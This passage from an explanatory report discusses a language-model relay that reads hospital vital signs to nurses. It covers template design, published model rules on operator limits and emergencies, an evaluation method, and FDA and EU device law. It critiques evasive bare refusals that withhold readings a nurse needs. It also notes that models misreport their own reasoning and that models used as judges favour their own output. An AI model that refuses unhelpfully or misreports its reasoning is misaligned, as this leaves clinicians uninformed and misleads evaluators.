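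Even when the template is fixed, the checker is there to catch faults in the lookup or the template, and it becomes essential if the hospital later lets a model write the sentences. It has to match each number to the right vital sign, time and patient. A checker that only looked for the number somewhere in the record would accept "saturation 76%", because 76 is the patient's pulse, and "saturation 94%", because that was the saturation an hour earlier. The checker also has to confirm that every requested reading is present, since a summary that omits the breathing rate may contain no wrong numbers.

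A list of permitted words is a safer check than a list of banned words, which might include "low" and "stable" but miss "comfortable", or the "only" in "only 91%". The templates need just a few dozen words. "Alert" can appear if a nurse recorded it, along with the time of that entry.

The remaining weakness is that the model can choose the wrong code. If the nurse asks, "What was her pressure before the pump started?", the model might return the code for the latest blood pressure. The nurse can notice the mistake because the answer includes the name of the vital sign and the time of the reading, although this is easier when the answer is shown on a screen than when it is spoken.

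This design loses much of what makes a language model attractive. A nurse who follows up with "And an hour ago?" may have to name the vital sign again. At handover, the system gives the incoming colleague a table of readings, and a nurse has to write any summary. The system can translate its reports only into languages for which a professional translator has prepared the templates.

The hospital also loses any warnings the model might have produced. A model given all three sets of readings could have flagged that the patient's breathing was slowing. A hospital that wants such warnings needs an alert system.

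The model has so little left to do that a hospital may not need it. Five labelled buttons would do nearly the same job, unless nurses need to ask by voice or in their own words.

### Three questions at 04:00

The nurse asks for the saturation, then whether the patient is all right, and then about the pump. The table gives three possible answers to each question. In this example, the relay shows the surgeon's instruction with every saturation reading.

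| Nurse's question | Compliant answer | Interpreting answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's her saturation?" | "Oxygen saturation: 91% on room air. Measured at 04:00 by finger oximeter. Surgeon's instruction, 22:00: call if saturation is below 92%." | "It's 91%, which is a little low but nothing to worry about." | "Please consult the patient's chart." |
| "Is she all right?" | "This system cannot assess patients. Readings at 04:00: breathing rate 9 per minute, oxygen saturation 91% on room air, pulse 76 per minute, blood pressure 114/70 mmHg, temperature 36.8 °C. Consciousness: not recorded at 04:00. Surgeon's instruction, 22:00: call if saturation is below 92%." | "She seems stable. Her pulse and blood pressure are normal." | "I can't answer that." |
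| "Should I stop the pump?" | "This system cannot advise on treatment. Follow the ward's opioid protocol or call the doctor on duty." The same readings and instruction follow. | "Yes. Her slow breathing suggests opioid toxicity." | "I'm not able to give medical advice." |

The interpreting answer to the first question gives the right number but could still do harm, because the surgeon wanted to be called at this saturation and the nurse hears that there is nothing to worry about. The second interpreting answer includes two normal readings but leaves out the two that have changed most.

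The third may be the best advice in the table. Under NEWS2 this patient needs an urgent review, and many clinicians would pause the pump while they checked her. But the model has no information about whether she is drowsy, and it might have answered "No" if the nurse had worded the question differently. Ye and colleagues report that small changes in wording or format can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. The nurse sees only one answer and cannot tell how easily it could have been different.

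The compliant answers to the second and third questions begin with a refusal, but they still give the nurse the readings, and the answer about the pump also tells her whom to ask. A bare "I can't answer that" could mislead her. She might think the relay has no readings, or that a privacy setting has blocked them. If the relay has answered every other question that night, she might take the refusal to mean that nothing needs her attention.

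Refusing to interpret the readings can also convey an interpretation. If a model said "She's fine" when the readings were normal but declined to comment when they were not, nurses would soon learn that a refusal meant abnormal readings. The wording therefore has to be the same for every patient, whatever the readings are.

### When a patient or relative asks

The hospital might also instruct the model never to tell anyone to call for help. This may seem harmless while only nurses use the relay, since they would be the ones responding. But if the relay runs on a bedside tablet, a patient or visiting relative can also use it, and the instruction may then conflict with the rules that developers publish for their models.

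In Anthropic's terms, the hospital is the "operator" and whoever asks is the "user". Askell and Carlsmith compare an operator to an employer, and want Claude to follow even unusual restrictions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Their example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers might take the answer as advice about delays. A hospital's ban on commenting on vital signs would easily meet that standard.

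Askell and Carlsmith let operators limit Claude's help, but not use Claude to prevent users from getting help they urgently need. An operator therefore could not completely ban Claude from urging people to get help. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should also refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if it cannot go into detail.

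If the patient asks, "I can't keep my eyes open, is my oxygen OK?", a model following these rules would say it cannot assess her and tell her to press the call bell, the quickest way to get emergency help on a ward. If a relative says, "I can't wake her," the model would tell the relative to get a nurse immediately, which it could do without revealing any readings.

What Claude should do is less clear when a nurse asks. Referring a nurse to emergency services adds little, and Claude should generally follow the hospital's ban on interpretation. But a breathing rate of 9 in a patient on opioids could be life-threatening, so Claude might add a warning anyway. The hospital cannot be sure that Claude will always follow the ban, and Anthropic does not intend such bans to be absolute.

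These rules describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may behave differently, and that some specialised models do not fully fit the text.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The Model Spec ranks rules and instructions by authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A hospital that built a relay on an OpenAI model would normally give instructions as a developer and could not override a root rule.

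OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a root-level rule that forbids a model to give out private or sensitive information about people, although what counts as private depends partly on context. A model following it should probably not read a patient's oxygen saturation to a relative unless the context shows that the patient has agreed. The rule gives less reason to withhold a patient's own readings from her.

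*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the early 2025 edition, lists an emergency rule headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". This suggests the model should give some help to a patient who cannot stay awake, or to a relative who cannot wake her. It also lists a developer-level rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which better suits a model that only relays readings. The headings do not settle what the model should do when a hospital has banned escalation, because that depends on the emergency rule's wording and level of authority.

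OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The list of changes does not mention emergencies, but it includes a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and a bare refusal seems to fall short of that principle. A hospital that uses an OpenAI model should check the current emergency rule before writing its own restrictions.

The template design prevents this conflict, but it also removes a safeguard. The model returns only a code, so it cannot tell anyone to press the call bell, whatever its developer intended. The hospital needs to replace that safeguard, and can do so by printing a fixed line with every answer that a patient or relative might see: "This system cannot tell whether someone is in danger. If you are worried, press the call bell." The line appears whatever the readings are, so it does not interpret them.

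It would be simpler to keep the relay on staff devices. A relative may not know that an oxygen saturation of 91% is worrying, and a model that explained the number might not help much. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, in which three models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers tested them directly, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem in their own words. People who used a model did no better than people without AI. Newer models may do better, since one of those tested was GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

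### A test for unwanted interpretation

Before a ward uses the relay, the hospital should measure how often its answers interpret the readings. A set of 300 different questions would be a reasonable start:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75 | "Sats?" |
| Request for a judgement | 75 | "Is that normal for her?" |
| Request for advice | 75 | "Should I stop the pump?" |
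| False or leading statement | 75 | "She's on two litres, so 91 is fine, isn't it?" |

The fictional records behind the questions should include normal, abnormal and missing readings. If patients or relatives can reach the relay, some questions should come from them, including some that describe an emergency.

The tester asks every question twice, once with normal readings and once with abnormal ones, and a program compares the two answers. Any difference apart from the readings needs an explanation, because it may be harmless rephrasing or the model may have reacted to the values. This comparison cannot catch a model that calls every patient "stable", so people also have to read the answers.

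Two clinicians, such as a nurse and a doctor, then rate the 300 answers about the abnormal or incomplete records. They work separately, using a written definition with examples to mark whether each answer interprets the readings. They also mark whether the answer gave every reading the question called for, because otherwise a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

Suppose the ratings for interpretation come out like this:

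| | Doctor: interprets | Doctor: does not interpret |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse: interprets** | 6 | 3 |
| **Nurse: does not interpret** | 3 | 288 |

They agree on 294 of the 300 answers, or 98%. Much of that agreement could be chance, since both mark nearly every answer as "does not interpret". Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Each clinician marks 3% of answers as interpreting, so two people who marked answers at random at that rate would agree 94.18% of the time (0.03² + 0.97²):

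κ = (0.98 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians had each marked half of the answers as interpreting and still agreed on 98%, kappa would be 0.96. Ye and colleagues warn that kappa can look low despite high agreement when one category is rare, as interpreting answers should be here. The hospital should therefore publish all four counts alongside kappa.

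For safety, an answer should count as interpreting if either clinician marks it as such. That gives 12 out of 300, or 4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 7%). On a ward where staff ask 200 questions a day in the same mix, 4% would mean about eight such answers a day. The hospital should also report the rate for each type of question. If nine of the 12 came from requests for a judgement, the rate for that type would be 12%, three times the overall rate.

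With the template design, the system should pass only if it makes no errors. Even 300 answers without an error only show that the true error rate is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as in the acceptance test.

A second language model could rate the answers more cheaply. However, Ye and colleagues note that models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and they recommend regular spot checks by people. Asking the relay's model whether it interpreted anything would be even less useful. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, so evaluators should score what the model does.

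The hospital should repeat the test after every model update, and run part of it every week in case something changes without notice. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally lowered a setting in ChatGPT that controls how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question, and did not restore it until 4 February.

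## Establishing the system's legal status

Even if a relay passes every test described so far, its supplier may not know whether it is legally a medical device. In the United States, the supplier of a device may have to register it with the FDA, get clearance before selling it, run a quality system, and report deaths and serious injuries linked to it. Suppliers of software outside the legal definition have none of these duties, so the hospital's own tests may be the only ones the software gets.

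The FDA classifies each function of a product separately, according to its intended use. A product's alarm can therefore be a medical device even if its display is not.

### The FDA's four questions

Congress created the relevant exclusion in 2016, in section 520(o)(1)(D) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software is not a device if it is for "transferring, storing, converting formats, or displaying" device data, "unless such function is intended to interpret or analyze" the data. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire, divides this test into four questions. If a supplier answers yes to question 1 and no to the others, its software is probably not a device.

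1. *Is the software solely for transferring, storing, converting or displaying data?* The 04:00 display is. The word "solely" comes from the FDA and not from the statute, but it matters less than it seems to, because a supplier can assess any other function separately.
2. *Does it control or alter a connected device?* A relay without write access does not.
3. *Does it generate alarms or alerts, rank patients on a shared display, or provide active monitoring so that staff can act immediately?* A list sorted by urgency does. A silent display is harder to classify, because staff may act on it immediately even though it never calls them.
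4. *Does it analyse or interpret the data?* If so, it may still qualify for a separate exclusion for clinical decision support.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) was the rule that first defined this category of software. The FDA accepted alarms about the system's own faults, so an alert that the feed has failed should not make the relay a device. It also allowed a data system to carry another device's command to an infusion pump, provided that the system did not create the command. A relay-only monitor is more restricted than the rule requires, since it has no connection that could carry such a command.

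Under the 2011 rule, software that changes the time on a connected device fell outside the category. A hospital that wants to synchronise the clocks on its bedside monitors should therefore use a separate tool instead of the relay.

### From excluding active monitoring to allowing it

In 2011 the FDA moved data systems from class III, its strictest class, to class I, its lightest. It excluded systems for active patient monitoring, meaning those that people would rely on "in deciding to take immediate clinical action". It did so because the class I rules did not control how fast a system transmitted data, and a late reading could be dangerous.

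The FDA stopped enforcing the class I requirements in 2015, and Congress then removed the software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems, Medical Image Storage Devices* (2022) says that unregulated display software "may or may not be intended for active patient monitoring". A display that the 2011 rule would have excluded because staff relied on it in urgent situations now appears able to escape regulation. Late data is still dangerous, and since the FDA sets no speed for software it does not regulate, the hospital has to set one in its acceptance test.

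The 2022 guidance appears to contradict itself, however. Its examples of regulated devices include a nurse station that acts as a secondary alarm by receiving and displaying information from a bedside monitor in intensive care. The station is meant to alert staff immediately that they may need to intervene.

The two passages could be reconciled if the alarm makes the station a device and the same screen without an alarm would not be one. The wording "may or may not" supports this reading. But the FDA also names in-hospital monitoring as a setting that requires a timely response, and it describes a remote display for a blood glucose meter as unregulated partly because nobody intends to use it for immediate action. This suggests urgent use could make even a display without an alarm a device.

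The first reading seems the better one for a plain relay, but the doubt is serious for a patient on an opioid pump. The conditions that make a silent relay safe also make it look more like a device. If a supplier promises that a named person will watch the screen and that a nurse will reach the bedside within 20 minutes, it is describing a display that staff rely on to respond urgently. Dropping those conditions might make the product look less like a device, but it would make the patient less safe. A supplier in this position should ask the FDA for a determination through a 513(g) request.

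Forwarded alarms are easier to classify. In 2011 the FDA allowed a data system to show the content and time of another device's alarm as part of a historical record. A log entry such as "Bedside monitor alarm: saturation below 92%, 04:00" fits that description. If the relay sends the same entry to a nurse's phone to bring the nurse at once, it is providing a secondary alarm, which is probably a device function even though the relay hasn't interpreted anything.

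### Interpretation that the FDA does not regulate

Some software that interprets patient data also escapes regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current view of this exclusion. The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from a measuring system.
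2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, rather than giving a directive or a specific diagnosis.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that only displays data does not need to meet these criteria, because the FDA does not count it as decision support.

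The legal status of a system that relays vital signs depends largely on whether the FDA considers its readings individual measurements or a pattern. The agency treats a single blood pressure result as medical information. It says that routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, but that repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor do. It describes a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a numerical cutoff. An article in the National Law Review criticised the FDA's earlier guidance for not explaining how many readings, taken how often, would form a pattern.

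In one of the FDA's examples, which closely matches the invented patient's case, software analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate to find signs of deterioration and alert a professional. The readings may come from the electronic record. The FDA classifies this as a device function that fails all four criteria, so a supplier cannot avoid regulation by taking the readings from the record instead of the bedside monitor.

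Urgency can disqualify software regardless of how many readings it uses. The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. It also cites automation bias, since people under time pressure have less opportunity to consider other information. An alert based only on the 04:00 saturation might not analyse a pattern, but it would probably still fail criterion 4 because of its urgency.

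The revised guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Such software fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who follow the agency, point out that the FDA could withdraw this leniency later. They saw no practical change in the FDA's decision to discuss urgency mainly under criterion 4, but the placement seems to matter because this leniency covers only failures of criterion 3.

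Whether software is legally a device therefore doesn't depend on whether it relays or interprets data. Under the guidance, software that interprets a potassium result by flagging a low level when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt from device status if the doctor can review the basis for the flag. A station that repeats a bedside alarm is a device even though it interprets nothing. Because "not a device" on a product sheet does not mean "relay-only", a contract needs to specify both the system's legal status and whether it only relays data.

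### Five versions of one product

The table lists five hypothetical versions of the same monitor and the likely legal status of each under the FDA's published guidance. The agency could decide differently about a real product.

| Version | What the nurse gets | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display | "Saturation 91%, 04:00" | Probably not a device, with some doubt if staff rely on it for immediate action |
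| Display with trend | A line through 97%, 94% and 91% | Uncertain |
| Threshold alert | A call because saturation is below 92% | Device |
| Risk score | "Risk of deterioration within 24 hours: 30%" | Device if it supports urgent decisions or analyses a pattern |
| Generated summary | A paragraph about the night's readings | Device if it interprets them; otherwise an open question |

The trend line's legal status is uncertain. In 2011, the FDA barred data systems from plotting or graphing data, on the grounds that this added knowledge to the data. The 2022 guidance does not repeat that restriction for graphs of readings, and the statute allows "displaying" data without limiting it to the original form. But the FDA's current web page, *Medical Device Data Systems*, still says that these systems do not modify the display of the data. If the bedside monitor draws the graph, the relay can avoid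 the problem by passing it on unchanged.

In 2011 the FDA excluded threshold alerts, which are alarms based on preset clinical limits, even for low-priority conditions. Its 2022 guidance says that generating alarms or alerts involves analysis or interpretation. At a town hall in March 2026, the FDA added that some alerts could qualify as unregulated decision support if they met all four criteria. The potassium flag is an example, but an alert that a patient's breathing may be failing is not, because the nurse has no time to review its basis.

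Under the FDA's guidance until January 2026, a risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output and failed criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the new version deletes this statement. It also lists a score for the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant among the products that the FDA does not intend to regulate. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that a prediction of death in hospital from near real-time measurements would fail criterion 4 if it was meant to guide immediate escalation.

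According to the town hall, 24-hour forecasts and scores for intensive care patients are not always devices. But a score used to send a nurse to the opioid patient immediately would be hard to defend as unregulated, and the hourly readings behind it would probably also count as a pattern. A NEWS2 total is simpler and its rules are public, which helps with criterion 4, but selling it as a trigger for emergency calls raises the same objection about urgency.

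### Whether free text is a format

The FDA did not anticipate generated summaries when it wrote its 2011 rule. It allows software to convert data from one format to another if the software follows "a preset specification". In 2011 it defined this as a standardised translation, such as converting the data to a PDF or to HL7's format for health records. A language model that turns the 04:00 readings into a paragraph also changes their form, but nobody has specified the paragraph in advance.

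The supplier's best argument is that the statutory exclusion refers only to "converting formats" and does not contain the phrase "preset specification". If the paragraph contains every reading and no judgement, it carries the same data as the table it came from. On this view, the legal test should be whether the software interpreted the readings, even if its wording varies.

A language model, by contrast, normally selects what to mention and how to word it. A supplier might set the model to give the same text whenever it receives the same readings, but that would not make the output a standardised translation, because an engineer could test a million sets of readings and still have no rule that gives the wording for the next one. If the FDA would not let a data system turn numbers into a graph in 2011, it seems unlikely to have accepted free text.

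The fixed template described earlier is in a stronger legal position because it follows a rule that anyone can read before the software runs, even if a language model helped to identify the nurse's question. A strict reader of the 2011 rule could still object that a sentence is a different form from a table.

If the summary includes a word like "settled" or "stable", the software has interpreted the data, so the supplier can no longer rely on the argument about formats and would have to use the decision-support exclusion. The FDA lists patient reports and summaries among the outputs that can meet criterion 3. It also does not intend to regulate software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings, with a diagnostic recommendation for a professional to review and finalise. But the same software would be a device if it analysed the image itself. Drawing conclusions from a night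 of oximeter readings is arguably closer to analysing the image than to summarising the radiologist's findings, and a colleague may need to act on the summary at once.

The FDA has not settled the question. At the town hall it said that software using a large language model may meet criterion 4 if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations, but that statement does not address whether free text counts as a format. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), which it says does not propose or implement any policy change. The agency is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

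The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices may not produce a category that suits systems that only relay vital signs. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes a scale from information that directs no action to fully autonomous action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of a "purely informational" output. Such a scale would place a risk score close to a relayed blood pressure reading, although only the score involves interpretation.

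For now, a supplier of free-text summaries should treat the summaries' legal status as an open question and ask the FDA before selling them. The status is clearer if patients or relatives will use the product. The FDA regards software that supports or makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, because criterion 3 covers only health professionals.

### Displays for glucose monitors

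Whether a glucose display is legally a device can depend heavily on the type of sensor and the intended use. A blood glucose meter gives individual readings. The FDA says that an app that shows these readings remotely is not a device if the person using the meter can also see them and the app is not intended for immediate clinical action. This remains true if the app also shows how long ago the last reading was taken.

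United States regulations have a category for secondary displays of readings from continuous glucose monitors, at 21 CFR 862.1350. The FDA created the category in 2015, when it authorised Dexcom's Share system. These displays are class II devices, the middle risk class, and are generally exempt from premarket review, but suppliers still have to register their products and meet special controls.

Software that does more than relay readings can lose that lighter treatment. The 2026 guidance gives the example of a program that analyses continuous glucose readings every 30 minutes to detect possible low glucose and notify a professional. The FDA calls this a device function and says it fails all four decision-support criteria.

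### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, software first has to qualify as a medical device. Under *MDCG 2019-11*, the EU guidance on medical software that officials revised in June 2025, software that only stores, communicates or retrieves data generally does not qualify. If it does qualify, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets its class:

- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration, or to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
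- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- Other medical device software is in class I.

A plain relay may therefore fall outside the rules as a means of communication. But a relay marketed for monitoring patients on opioids could be a class IIb device, even if it makes no sound. A threshold alert for those patients would probably be in IIb. A risk score or a summary that interprets the readings could be in IIb or III, depending on the decisions it supports. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any product in class IIa or above.

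Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The supplier then takes on further duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A simple alert based on a threshold that a clinician sets by hand is probably not AI under the Act, so an AI risk score could carry duties that the alert does not.

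Those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European directives and do not contain Rule 11. Some software can therefore be in a lower class there than in the EU, although vital-sign monitoring can still be in class IIa or IIb. The regulator, the MHRA, has planned to raise the class of some software, so a supplier needs to check the current rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

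England also has safety standards for health software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to manage clinical risks, and DCB0160 places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the software, such as a hospital.

### The incentive to leave out alarms

The American rules give a supplier a reason to leave out alarms whether or not patients would be safer with them. The supplier can probably sell a plain display without contacting the FDA. Adding a call at 92% subjects that function to the device requirements, which add cost and delay. The supplier may then present the lack of alarms as a safety feature, even though it left them out mainly for regulatory reasons.

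The rules can also push suppliers towards less useful predictions. A score that estimates the risk of death over the next year may escape enforcement, but one that warns a nurse about the next hour probably will not. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA's changes put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores that haven't been properly validated can harm patients. A hospital could have an unregulated score that few people can check, while lacking a simple alarm that everyone understands.

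The FDA has good reasons to regulate alarms, since staff come to rely on them. In the Dexcom and Philips recalls described earlier, the FDA could classify and publish the faults because the products were medical devices. If an unregulated relay lost the same data, the hospital might have to find out for itself.

The weakness of FDA review is that it examines only the functions a product has, so a supplier does not have to tell the agency why it left out an alarm. The hospital has to ask the supplier to justify the omission, and should not accept regulatory costs as a justification.

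Because the FDA assesses functions separately, a supplier can add an alarm without turning the display into a regulated device, though the agency may consider how the display affects the alarm's safety. A hospital can also keep a relay that has no alarm and buy the alarm from another company. Regulators could further reduce the incentive to leave alarms out by giving simple vital-sign alerts a less demanding regulatory route, as the FDA did for secondary glucose displays. That route would need to include tests of speed and reliability, because a patient with breathing problems can die within minutes if an alert is late or missed.
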